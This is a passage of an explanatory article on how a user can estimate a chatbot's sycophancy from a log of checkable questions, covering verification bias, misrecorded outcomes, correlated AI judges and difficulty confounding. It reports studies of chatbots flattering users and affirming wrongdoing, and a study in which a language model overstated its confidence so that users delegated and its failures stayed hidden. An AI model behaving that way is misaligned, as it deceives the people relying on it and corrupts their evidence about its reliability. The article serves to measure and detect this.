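Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the evaluation. In a log, the user would give each question a deadline when asking it and leave it out of the calculation until the deadline passes, even if the outcome is known sooner. "Will the boiler last until March?" is a better entry than "Will the boiler last?" because either answer will be known by March.

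A deadline also reminds the user to record that nothing happened. Paleka and colleagues point out that datasets built from news reports contain too many events that occurred, because newspapers seldom report that something unsurprising did not happen. Similarly, a user notices when a boiler breaks down but may never think to record that one worked all winter.

Even with deadlines, quick and slow questions may differ in how often the chatbot copies the user. Suppose that half of the questions settle after 2 weeks on average and half after 50. The chatbot copies the user on 10% of the quick ones and 30% of the slow ones, perhaps because it is less sure of the slow ones, so the average bias is 20%. After half a year, only about a fifth of the outcomes come from slow questions, and the expected estimate is 14%. It rises to 16% after a year and 17% after two. A user might conclude from this rise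 that the chatbot was becoming more sycophantic, although its behaviour had not changed. It is safer to calculate s separately for questions with short deadlines and apply the result only to them.

### Checking some answers more than others

Selective verification means checking some kinds of answer more often than others. Users can easily do it by accident, because a chatbot's disagreement gives them a reason to look up the answer, while its agreement may seem to settle the question. Suppose the user in the worked example finds out what was true for 60% of disagreements but only 20% of agreements.

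| | All 1,000 answers | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| User right, chatbot agreed | 616 | 123 |
| User right, chatbot disagreed | 84 | 50 |
| User wrong, chatbot agreed | 96 | 19 |
| User wrong, chatbot disagreed | 204 | 122 |
| True agreement rate (A_R) | 88% | 71% |
| False agreement rate (A_W) | 32% | 14% |
| Estimated bias (s) | 20% | −15% |

Based on the checked answers, the chatbot appears to contradict the user more than it copies them, and checking more answers the same way would only make the user more confident of this. Checking agreements more often than disagreements is also misleading. A suspicious user who checks 60% of agreements and 20% of disagreements would estimate this chatbot's bias at 54%, and would estimate a bias of 29% for a chatbot that had none.

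This distortion arises when, within a row, agreements and disagreements have different chances of being in the sample. Checking more of the cases in which the user was wrong does not cause it by itself, because A_R and A_W come from separate rows. Missing half of one row at random makes that row's rate less precise but does not shift it.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients with a positive result on a cheap test are more likely to have the expensive test that shows whether they are really ill, so the patients with a known diagnosis are not typical of everyone who took the cheap one. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that also works for a log:

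1. Count all agreements and disagreements in the log, including those without an outcome. Here there are 712 and 288.
2. Among the checked agreements, find how often the user was right, and do the same for the checked disagreements. The results here are 86.5% and 29.2%.
3. Apply these shares to the full counts. The user was right in 86.5% of 712 agreements, which is 616, and in 29.2% of 288 disagreements, which is 84.

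This restores the original table and the bias of 20%. Dividing each checked count by its checking rate gives the same result. For example, 123 answers checked at a rate of 20% represent about 616 answers. Both methods require the user to log unchecked answers too, because the checking rates are unknown without them.

The corrected estimate is less precise than one based on randomly chosen answers. With 1,000 logged answers and 315 outcomes, its standard error is about 4.8 percentage points. If the user had chosen the same number of answers at random and used the same method, the standard error would have been about 4.1 points. Closing that gap would take about 40% more logged answers. Most of the lost precision comes from the false agreements, because the user has outcomes for only 19 of them and each one stands for five.

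Unchecked answers are useful even if the user checks at random, because they show how often the chatbot agrees overall. If the user learns 30% of outcomes and also counts the unchecked answers, detecting a bias of 20% takes about 87 checked answers instead of the 134 calculated earlier without them. This shortens the wait from 99 weeks to about 64. The saving depends on the strong assumption that the user was right as often in unchecked agreements as in checked ones, and likewise for disagreements.

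The whole correction assumes that the checked agreements are typical of all agreements, which is false if users learn of mistakes more often than of correct agreements. A user who acts on a wrong view that the chatbot agreed with may find out when something breaks, whereas correct agreements often pass unnoticed. Suppose the user learns the outcome of 60% of false agreements, 20% of true agreements and 30% of disagreements. The uncorrected estimate of s is then 32%, and the correction raises it to 38%, further from the true 20%. This happens because mistakes are heavily overrepresented among the checked agreements, which the user can't detect from the log.

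### Choosing entries at random

Random selection avoids the need for this assumption. For each new question, the user rolls a die before reading the chatbot's reply and commits to finding the outcome if the die shows a 1 or a 2. The selection then can't depend on whether the chatbot agreed, whether the user was right or how much the question turned out to matter. Checking a random third of the entries gives better evidence than checking a larger number chosen because something seemed wrong.

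The chances can differ between answers, as long as the user knows them. For example, a user can look up every disagreement, roll the die only for agreements, and count each checked agreement three times. The user should also log outcomes found by chance, but mark them as unselected and leave them out of this calculation.

This works only for questions that the user can settle with some effort, such as by reading the warranty or calling the manufacturer. Some of the selected questions will still have no outcome, and these can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that the user selects 100 entries and settles 90. The chatbot agreed with the user in 53 of the 61 entries where the user was right and in 9 of the 29 where the user was wrong. It also agreed in the 10 entries that the user couldn't settle. If the user was right in all 10, the estimate of s is 20%, and if the user was wrong in all of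 them, it is 36%. A shorter list of questions that the user can nearly always settle may therefore be more informative than a long one with many gaps.

### Outcomes that appear only when the user acts

For some questions, whether the user learns the outcome depends on the chatbot's answer. Suppose a user writes, "I think a new thermostat will fix the boiler." If the chatbot agrees, the user buys one and finds out whether it works. If the chatbot disagrees, the user calls an engineer, who replaces the pump, and nobody learns whether a new thermostat would have worked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Bail is a standard example, because a court can observe whether a defendant commits another crime only if the judge releases them.

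If the user never acts against the chatbot's advice, every checked answer is an agreement. A_R and A_W are then both 100%, and the formula gives a bias of 100% for any chatbot. Weighting can't correct this because there are no checked disagreements to weight. If the user in the worked example goes ahead anyway after 20% of disagreements, the estimate is 68%. Weighting could correct that in principle, but people are probably most willing to ignore a chatbot when they are sure of themselves. If they are right more often in those cases than in other disagreements, the corrected estimate will still be wrong.

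The chatbot's replies can also influence which outcomes the user sees. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a model in which a user repeatedly decides whether to delegate a task to an AI agent. In each round:

1. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success on the task is high or low.
2. It reports high or low confidence to the user.
3. The user either pays a fee to delegate the task, which may fail, or does it herself, which takes more effort but always works.
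4. She observes whether the agent succeeds only if she delegated.

The agent may be honest or strategic, and a strategic agent tries to collect as many fees as possible. The user doesn't know which kind she has, or how capable it is. Arghal and colleagues prove that, over two rounds, honest reporting by the strategic agent is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation for honesty. A strategic agent can also have a reason to understate its confidence, though only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. If the agent expects to fail, reporting low confidence leads the user to do the task herself, so she never sees it fail.

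Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it the true chance of success for each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68% of what the user could gain from delegating. Most of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understands the agent's incentives can't recover it.

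The game is about reported confidence, not agreement with a stated view, and the researchers gave the model a reason to seek fees. It doesn't show that ordinary chatbots try to hide their failures. But the user's evidence can have the same gap without such a motive. If a chatbot honestly sounds unsure about hard questions, users will ignore it on those questions, and their logs will contain mostly easy ones. The chatbot's own accuracy (q) will then look too high. If it also copies the user more when it is unsure, s will look too low.

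Choosing at random whether to follow the advice would solve the problem, but few people would decide whether to buy a thermostat that way. A user could reasonably do it for low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as which of two routes is faster. For other decisions, the log should include only questions whose outcome becomes known whatever the user decides, such as "Is the thermostat faulty?" if the engineer tests it during the visit.

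### From checkable questions to personal advice

Many people ask chatbots about matters that no outcome will settle. Pew Research Center found that 20% of American chatbot users ask for emotional support or advice and 42% ask for medical advice, with some overlap. Medical answers are partly checkable because a later diagnosis may confirm or refute them. A user who has measured a low agreement bias on warranties and train times may hope that it is equally low on a quarrel with a friend.

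*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image instead of a specific claim. If a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the chatbot replies, "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's stated view but tells them something pleasant. A log would record this as a disagreement and miss the sycophancy, and many such entries would lower s.

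Cheng and colleagues compared the replies of 11 models, most of them now dated, with human judgements. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's actions an average of 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts. Human judgements replace the missing outcomes here, so the results depend on whose judgements are used. The forum posts again provide no equivalent of A_R.

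A high rate of social sycophancy doesn't by itself show that s on factual questions is a poor guide, because chatbots with a low s might also flatter less. Vennemeyer and colleagues found some evidence that the two can vary separately. They recorded the internal activity of open models when the models agreed with false claims, agreed with true ones or praised the user. For each behaviour, they calculated the average difference between activity with and without it, then added or subtracted that difference while the model was answering. This changed how often the model showed the chosen behaviour and left the other two almost unchanged. They conclude that reducing agreement with false beliefs does not necessarily reduce flattery.

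That experiment shows that the behaviours can change separately, which removes the reason to assume that a low s extends to the others. It doesn't show how often that assumption would be wrong, and a company that trains a chatbot to be less sycophantic may well reduce several of the behaviours at once. The experiment also tested praise rather than personal advice, and it altered the models internally, which users can't do.

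Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence about advice. They took ten conflicts from the same Reddit forum, all from posts whose readers had blamed the poster, and rewrote them as questions a student might ask. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without any background on the user, five models gave sycophantic replies between 30% and 73% of the time. The researchers then gave the models a short profile of each of the 38 students, based on their two weeks of queries. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

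Many chatbots keep a profile of this kind as "memory". If a user logs factual questions in fresh chats with memory off but asks for personal advice with memory on, the conditions differ as well as the subject. Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the model's explanations of political topics matched the students' views. The match became closer only when the model could infer those views from earlier queries, so the two forms of sycophancy depended on context in different ways.

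Waiting for an outcome helps less with advice because the advice can change the outcome. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. If a user doesn't apologise after such a conversation and the friendship ends, they might take this as proof that the friend was unreasonable, as the chatbot had suggested. The user's satisfaction is no better a test because participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more.

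Some personal questions contain a prediction that the user can check. A user who asks "Was I right to cancel?" can't check the answer against an outcome, but might add "I think she'll still be angry on Friday", which can be checked. The user can log the chatbot's answers to such predictions separately and estimate s from them, though at the rates above this will take years unless they ask for a lot of advice. The estimate would cover the chatbot's predictions about what other people will do. A chatbot could correctly predict that the friend will be angry and still assure the user that cancelling was right.

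## Outcomes that are recorded wrongly or remain ambiguous

Even when every question gets an outcome, the user may record some outcomes wrongly. Suppose the manufacturer refuses to repair the boiler but later pays half the bill out of goodwill. A user who thought the warranty was still valid could easily record having been right, although the warranty had lapsed. Another user might misread the letter or look up the terms for a different model. Such errors make the estimate of s less precise, and they can also make an unbiased chatbot look sycophantic or hide part of a real bias.

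### Random errors

Suppose the user in the worked example records the wrong outcome for a random 10% of yes-or-no questions. Each error moves an entry from one row of the table to the other but doesn't change whether the chatbot agreed.

| | Correct outcomes | 10% outcome error |
|---|---|---|
| User right, chatbot agreed | 616 | 564 |
| User right, chatbot disagreed | 84 | 96 |
| User wrong, chatbot agreed | 96 | 148 |
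| User wrong, chatbot disagreed | 204 | 192 |
| True agreement rate (A_R) | 88% | 85% |
| False agreement rate (A_W) | 32% | 44% |
| Estimated bias (s) | 20% | 29% |

With an unbiased chatbot, the same errors would raise the estimate from 0% to 11%.

The estimate rises because the user has more right views to misplace than wrong ones. Of the 700 right views, 70 end up among the recorded mistakes, where they make up 21% of the 340 entries. Only 30 wrong views go the other way, and they make up 5% of the 660 recorded successes. The chatbot agrees with right views much more often than with wrong ones, so the misplaced right views raise A_W considerably, while the misplaced wrong views lower A_R only a little. If k_R and k_W are the shares of misplaced entries among the recorded successes and the recorded mistakes, then

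recorded s = s + (k_W − k_R) × (A_R − A_W)

In the worked example, the second term is (0.206 − 0.045) × 0.56, or about 0.09. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives equivalent formulas for medical tests, where an imperfect reference test classifies some healthy patients as sick and some sick patients as healthy.

If the user is right half the time, k_R and k_W are equal and the distortion in s disappears, but the chatbot's accuracy would still appear to be 78% instead of 85%. The distortion in s grows as the user is right more often. This table shows the bias that an unbiased chatbot would appear to have.

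| Outcome error | User right 50% | User right 70% | User right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 0% | 6% | 22% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% | 34% |

When some outcomes are recorded wrongly, checking more answers makes false alarms more likely. If 10% of outcomes are wrong and the user is right 70% of the time, a test at the 5% level would flag an unbiased chatbot in about 30% of logs with 134 checked answers and 78% of logs with 500.

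*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that medical researchers usually expect random misclassification to make an effect look smaller. In the log, the gap between A_R and A_W does shrink, from 56 points to 42. But s depends on the sum of A_R and A_W, and a wrongly recorded outcome can make the user and the chatbot both look mistaken when both were right. This happened in 62 of the 148 recorded false agreements.

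### Errors that favour the user

People are probably more likely to excuse their own mistakes than to invent them. If the user records 20% of their mistakes as successes and makes no other recording errors, A_W stays at 32%, but A_R falls to 84% because the recorded successes now include 60 wrong views. The estimate of s falls from 20% to 16%. With the same errors, an unbiased chatbot would seem to contradict the user slightly, with an estimated s of about −5%.

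The user also loses a fifth of the recorded mistakes, which were already scarce. A log of 172 answers then has about 50% power to detect the bias instead of 80%, and restoring 80% would take about 350 answers.

The effect is stronger if the chatbot's agreement makes the user more forgiving. The user might consider a mistaken interpretation reasonable because the chatbot shared it. If the user excuses 40% of the mistakes the chatbot agreed with and 10% of the others, the number of errors is almost the same as before, but the estimated bias falls to 10%.

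In the extreme case, the user's own opinion is recorded as the outcome. No view in the log then counts as wrong, so A_W and s are undefined, and the chatbot's measured accuracy is how often it agrees with the user. The biased chatbot in the worked example would appear 71% accurate, an unbiased one 64%, and one that always agreed 100%. The user's confidence after the conversation can't replace an outcome either, as the number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths showed.

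A user who can't decide whether they were right should leave the entry out. If the user in the example had left out those 60 mistakes instead of recording them as successes, the log would be smaller, but the estimate would stay at 20%. Leaving entries out works only if the decision to do so doesn't depend on whether the chatbot agreed, because selective omission causes the same distortion as selective verification.

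### Correcting the table

If the user knows how often they record the wrong outcome, they can correct the estimate. The standard method comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, who showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. Let e_R be the share of right views that the user records as wrong, and e_W the share of wrong views that they record as right. Then

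true share right = (recorded share right − e_W) / (1 − e_R − e_W)

For a log, the user applies the formula separately to agreements and disagreements. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe the same procedure for comparing groups of patients. With 10% random error, both error rates are 0.10:

1. The chatbot agreed 712 times, and the log has the user right in 564 of these, or 79.2%. The corrected share is (0.792 − 0.10)/0.80 = 86.5%, or 616 cases.
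2. It disagreed 288 times, and the log has the user right in 96, or 33.3%. The corrected share is 29.2%, or 84 cases.
3. Subtracting these from 712 and 288 leaves 96 and 204 wrong views, which restores the original table and the bias of 20%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Measuring a bias of 20% to within 10 points would take about 506 checked answers instead of 337, even if the user knew the error rates exactly. With 25% outcome error, it would take about 1,240. As errors become more common, the correction's denominator shrinks, which magnifies chance fluctuations in the log. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability when researchers correct the scores of a weak AI judge.

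In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested an equivalent correction on simulated medical studies with 50 to 1,000 patients. The correction was accurate when the errors of the new test and the reference test were independent. When more than 90% or fewer than 10% of patients had the disease, it sometimes gave impossible values, such as a rate above 100%. A user who is right 95% of the time could also get impossible values for A_W.

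Guessing the error rates is also risky. In Sherwin's example of 110 patients, the new test seems to detect 76% of the sick and clear 80% of the healthy. If being sick stands for holding a mistaken view, as in the earlier comparison with medical tests, s is the second rate minus the first, or 4%. Assuming that the reference test detects 90% of the sick and clears 85% of the healthy changes the new test's rates to 91% and 86%, so s becomes −5%. If the reference test instead detects 75% and clears 90%, Sherwin's corrected rates are 85% and 100%, and s becomes 15%. The same data can therefore make a chatbot appear to contradict the user or to copy them, depending on the guess. A user who has to guess should try several plausible error rates and report the range of results.

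### Estimating the error rates

It is better to measure the errors by settling some of the questions again. The user picks entries at random from each of the four cells, returns to the original source and records the outcome without looking at the old one. If the re-check shows that the user was right in 42% of the sampled false agreements, the user moves 42% of that whole cell to the true agreements, and corrects the other cells in the same way. In *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013) found in simulations that this kind of correction was more precise than one based on error rates. The correction also works if the user makes more recording errors when the chatbot agreed. But shares such as the 42% depend on how often the user is right, so they must come from the same log.

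The error rates are uncertain too, because the user estimates them from a small sample of re-checks. Suppose the user re-checks 100 entries, finds 10 errors and assumes that both error rates are 10%. The true figure could easily be 7% or 13%. In the log of 506 answers, this uncertainty would widen the interval for s from ±10 points to about ±13.

To reduce this uncertainty, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare an AI judge with human judgements on about 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers, then collect more of whichever kind would narrow the final interval most. In a log, the recorded mistakes are usually most worth re-checking because they are fewer and contain more misplaced entries. If the user in the worked example re-checked only the 340 recorded mistakes and corrected every error there, the estimate would fall from 29% to 18%.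 The remaining errors would be mistakes recorded as successes, which would slightly favour the user.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that an expert needed an average of 13 minutes to settle a forecasting question carefully, even with help from AI. At that rate, 134 answers would take 29 hours.

If nobody can be sure of the truth, a friend can settle the same questions independently. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* similarly recommends having several experts interpret the same medical results. If two judges each make random errors at a rate of e, they disagree in d = 2e(1 − e) of cases, and solving for e gives

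e = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] / 2

If two checkers disagree on 18% of outcomes, each is wrong about 10% of the time. This estimate assumes that they make errors equally often and independently. If both rely on the same misleading website, they will agree on the wrong outcome, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

### Another chatbot as judge

A chatbot with web access could settle every entry in the log in minutes. Bosse and colleagues used three Gemini 3 Pro agents to settle 1,499 forecasting questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of them at random and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have discarded. A 2% rate of wrong answers would matter little in most logs. But the researchers had selected questions that an AI could settle unambiguously, and entries in a personal log are often vaguer.

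A judge that makes the same mistakes as the logged chatbot is a bigger problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models, now dated, answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar errors. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

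*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and by one measure the three together provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. If two judges with error rates of 10% had this correlation, the disagreement formula would put their error rate at 4%. The correlation may differ for outcomes in a log, because the models were choosing between responses rather than looking up facts.

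Correlated errors also undermine the correction. Suppose an AI judge is wrong on 10% of questions overall, but on half of the questions that the chatbot in the worked example would get wrong by itself. The chatbot's own accuracy then appears to be 91% instead of 85%. The uncorrected estimate of s is 22%, which happens to be close to the truth, but correcting for a 10% error rate would lower it to 9%. For an unbiased chatbot, the corrected A_W would be −10%, which is impossible. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues likewise found that the correction failed when the errors of the two medical tests were clearly correlated.

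If the user tells the judge what they believed, the judge may side with them too, and its errors will favour the user. The judge should therefore get only the question, the settlement criteria and the source. Someone still needs to check a random sample of its decisions against the source by hand.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

Some correctly recorded outcomes look like errors. If a chatbot gives a train a 70% chance of arriving on time and the train is late, the user should record that it was late. Even when such forecasts are sound, 30% of the trains will be late. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question provides a single draw from a range of possible outcomes.

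Chance outcomes can still distort s as much as wrong records do. For example, a user and an unbiased chatbot might answer 1,000 forecasting questions, each with one answer that has a 70% chance of coming true. Each picks the likelier answer 90% of the time, independently of the other. The user is right 660 times, and the chatbot agrees in 570 of these cases, or 86%. The user is wrong 340 times, and the chatbot agrees in 250 of these, or 74%, usually because both picked the likelier answer and it didn't come true. The formula gives a bias of 60%, even though the chatbot never copies the user.

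Forecasts therefore don't belong in the same table as questions about settled facts. They need a log of probabilities.

### Measuring a shift in probabilities

Suppose the user thinks a train has a 20% chance of being on time. They write this down, then ask the chatbot for a probability in a fresh chat without stating their view. In another fresh chat, they ask again and mention their 20%. If the chatbot gives 60% in the first chat and 45% in the second, its estimate has moved towards the user's.

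*BASIL* measures such changes in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a move from 90% to 99% is much larger than one from 50% to 59%. In log odds, the chatbot moved from 0.41 to −0.20 and the user's number is −1.39, so the chatbot moved 0.61 of a possible 1.79, or about a third of the way to the user's number.

In a third chat, the user can attribute the 20% to a colleague, as *BASIL* does with a third party. If the chatbot then gives 50%, or zero in log odds, 0.41 of the shift would have happened whoever held the opinion, and 0.20 depended on the opinion being the user's. Answers vary between chats, so asking each version several times and averaging the log odds gives a more reliable estimate. Answers of 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so the user can replace them with 1% and 99%.

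Measuring how far the chatbot shifts towards the user doesn't require verified outcomes. If the shift averaged 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1 across questions, about two dozen questions would be enough to detect it with 80% power.

The user needs outcomes to tell whether the shift improved the forecasts. If the user's 20% came from reliable information that the chatbot lacked, Bayes' rule would justify moving even further, to about 27%. If both had relied on the same timetable, the chatbot should have stayed at 60%. The user can compare the Brier scores of the forecasts made with and without the stated view. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the train is on time, the chatbot's 60% scores 0.16 and its 45% scores 0.30. But one train provides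 little evidence about the chatbot. Even distinguishing a 70% event rate from a 60% one requires about 181 outcomes.

### Writing settlement criteria in advance

The user can prevent many outcome errors by deciding, before reading the chatbot's answer, what would count as being right. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has two labels for questions it can't settle. It calls a question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. It doesn't score either kind. Bosse and colleagues put its historical rate of annulments at about 8%, even though moderators review questions before publication.

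Vague words are a common cause of ambiguous outcomes. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and they needed an arbiter.

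A user can adapt these rules from Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* to a personal log:

1. Define the words that decide the answer. "Does the warranty lapse?" could mean that the written terms say so or that the manufacturer refuses to pay.
2. Name the source that will settle the question, and a substitute in case it isn't available.
3. Describe the likeliest borderline case and how to record it, such as a goodwill payment.
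4. Set a deadline, and write down what would count as a yes and what would count as a no.
5. Imagine asking someone who can see the future. If they would need to know what the question means before answering, it is too vague.
6. Choose questions that take no more than about 15 minutes to settle.

The short version of a question also has to match the criteria used to settle it. *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* discusses a market on the exchange Kalshi where the two differed, and many traders lost money. The chatbot answers the question the user typed. If the user asks whether the warranty "stays valid" but settles the log entry by whether the manufacturer pays, a correct answer can look like a mistake. The user should therefore include the criteria in the prompt.

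Metaculus doesn't let people settle the public questions they write. They can settle their own private questions, but earn no points for doing so. A user who keeps a log usually has to both write and settle the entries, but can ask a friend to settle the doubtful ones without seeing the user's view or the chatbot's answer. If the user later finds that an outcome was recorded wrongly, they should correct it and keep the original entry. They should check the cases they got right just as carefully as the ones they got wrong, because rechecking only the latter would bias the log in their favour.

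## Changes in question difficulty and in the chatbot

A user can record every outcome correctly and still find a bias that doesn't exist. The questions a user gets wrong are often hard, and the chatbot probably makes more mistakes on them too. If so, it will share more of the user's wrong views than expected from its overall accuracy, even if it copies none of them. The time needed to fill a log adds to the problem, because over months or years the user starts asking different questions and the company changes the model.

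### How difficulty imitates sycophancy

Suppose that the chatbot's own accuracy, which the formula for s treats as constant, is q_R on the questions the user gets right and q_W on the questions the user gets wrong. In the copying model, the agreement rates become

A_R = s + (1 − s)q_R

A_W = s + (1 − s)(1 − q_W)

and the formula gives

A_R + A_W − 1 = s + (1 − s)(q_R − q_W)

The last term is the distortion. If q_R is 92% and q_W is 70%, an unbiased chatbot agrees with 92% of right views and 30% of wrong ones, so the formula gives a bias of 22%. If the true bias were 20%, the formula would give 38%. Comparing the chatbot's accuracy in the two rows works for questions with more than two answers, but it has the same distortion.

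Accuracies like these could arise if about half of the questions were so easy that the user and the chatbot always got them right, and the chatbot was right on 70% of the rest. All of the user's mistakes would then come from the harder half. The chatbot's overall accuracy would still be about 85%, as in the worked example, so the user couldn't tell from it that the chatbot was less accurate on the harder questions.

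A longer log narrows the interval around the false result without correcting it. With 134 checked answers, the 95% interval for this unbiased chatbot would typically run from 7% to 37%, and about four in five logs would seem to show a bias. With 1,340 checked answers, the interval would run from 17% to 27%, and almost every log would seem to show a bias.

Differences in difficulty can also make a bias look smaller than it is. A heating engineer may know more than the chatbot about old boilers and less about tax law. If the chatbot's own accuracy is 80% on questions the engineer gets right and 95% on questions the engineer gets wrong, a true bias of 20% will be estimated as 8%.

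### Comparing questions of similar difficulty

The simplest remedy is to sort the questions into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and estimate s within each. Suppose half the questions in the worked example are easy and half are hard. The user is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and the chatbot's own accuracy is 95% on the easy questions and 75% on the hard ones. The overall figures are still 70% for the user and 85% for the chatbot. The chatbot copies the user 20% of the time in both groups.

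| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Chatbot agreed with right view | 432 (96%) | 200 (80%) | 632 (90%) |
| User wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Chatbot agreed with wrong view | 12 (24%) | 100 (40%) | 112 (37%) |
| Estimated bias (s) | 20% | 20% | 28% |

The estimated bias is correct within each group, but it is 28% in the combined table. For an unbiased chatbot with the same accuracies, the estimate would be zero in each group and about 10% in the combined table.

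To get a single number, the user averages the estimates from the groups instead of adding up the cells. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which medical researchers have used since 1959 to combine results from different groups of patients, has a version for differences between rates. It gives each group the weight

w = n_R × n_W / (n_R + n_W)

where n_R and n_W are the numbers of right and wrong views in that group. Here the weights are 45 for the easy group and 125 for the hard one. The hard group counts for almost three quarters of the result because the easy group has so few wrong views.

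Sorting the questions raises the number of answers needed. With these two groups and Mantel–Haenszel weights, detecting a bias of 20% takes about 221 checked answers instead of the 172 calculated earlier, and the easy group then has only 11 wrong views. Weighting both groups equally raises the number to about 262. Detecting the bias within the easy group alone would take a log of more than 700 answers.

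Smaller groups increase the number of verified outcomes needed. If the user sorted the log into groups of three similar questions, 37% of the groups would contain only right views or only wrong ones, and these groups would contribute nothing to the estimate. Even if all the questions were equally difficult and sorting was unnecessary, the user would need about 237 verified outcomes instead of 172. For most personal logs, two or three broad groups are enough.

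### Measuring difficulty

The log already contains one measure of difficulty, the confidence the user recorded before reading the reply. If that confidence matched the user's real chance of being right on each question, grouping questions by confidence would remove the distortion completely. Among questions the user had the same chance of getting right, which ones they got wrong would be down to luck, so those questions would be no harder for the chatbot than the others.

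Real confidence is less reliable than this. A user may be 90% sure of something they know well and 90% sure of a popular myth, and the chatbot may get only the myth wrong. Suppose the user in the two-group example puts a random fifth of the questions in the wrong group. An unbiased chatbot would then appear to have a bias of about 7%, compared with 10% without any sorting, so the sorting would remove only about a third of the distortion.

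The user has to label each question easy or hard before learning the outcome, because people tend to call a question hard after they get it wrong. If the hard group contained exactly the user's mistakes, neither group would have both right and wrong views to compare. The tone of the chatbot's reply is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the user's stated view may have influenced it.

A regression can take several measures of difficulty into account without splitting the log into ever smaller groups. The user codes a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then fits

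chatbot right = a + s × (user right) + b × (difficulty)

by ordinary least squares. The coefficient of "user right" is the estimate of s. If the only measure of difficulty is whether a question is easy or hard, this gives exactly the Mantel–Haenszel result. Further terms could cover the subject or the user's confidence, though 40 wrong views can't support many of them.

Logistic regression is more common for yes-or-no results, but its coefficient is a log odds ratio, not s. In the example above, the chatbot's accuracy is 96% and 76% in the easy group and 80% and 60% in the hard one, a difference of 20 points in both. The odds ratios are 7.6 and 2.7, so a logistic model would make the chatbot appear to copy more on easy questions.

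Jain and colleagues used a linear regression to measure how a user's chat history affects sycophancy. They gave each of their ten advice scenarios its own constant, so that scenarios where models are more agreeable could not distort the comparison. Researchers can do this because they put the same question to a model many times. In a personal log, each question usually appears once, so the user has to rely on rough groups of similar questions.

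### Asking without a stated view

Instead of estimating how hard a question is for the chatbot, the user can open a second chat and ask the same question without stating a view. Once the outcomes arrive, these neutral answers give q_R and q_W directly. If g is the difference between them, the corrected bias is

s = (A_R + A_W − 1 − g) / (1 − g)

In the two-group example, the uncorrected estimate is 27.6% and g is 9.5%, so the correction gives (0.276 − 0.095)/0.905, or 20%. The user doesn't need to label the questions by difficulty. Answers can differ by chance between two chats, which makes g less precise but doesn't make it systematically too high or too low.

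The neutral question should match the original except that it leaves out the user's view. The user should ask it in a second chat with the same model, settings and memory, and on the same day, because a later update could change the answer. Asking both versions doubles the number of questions but not the number of outcomes to find, and outcomes are usually scarcer than questions.

### When the bias itself depends on difficulty

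Grouping by difficulty removes the distortion from q_R and q_W, but the chatbot may also copy the user more on hard questions than on easy ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* suggests that it does. The study tested six models on about 3,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Each model first answered without seeing an opinion, then again with a sentence such as "I think the answer might be B", where B was a wrong option that the model had not chosen. The models answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step.

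These are the rates at which three of the models switched to the user's option.

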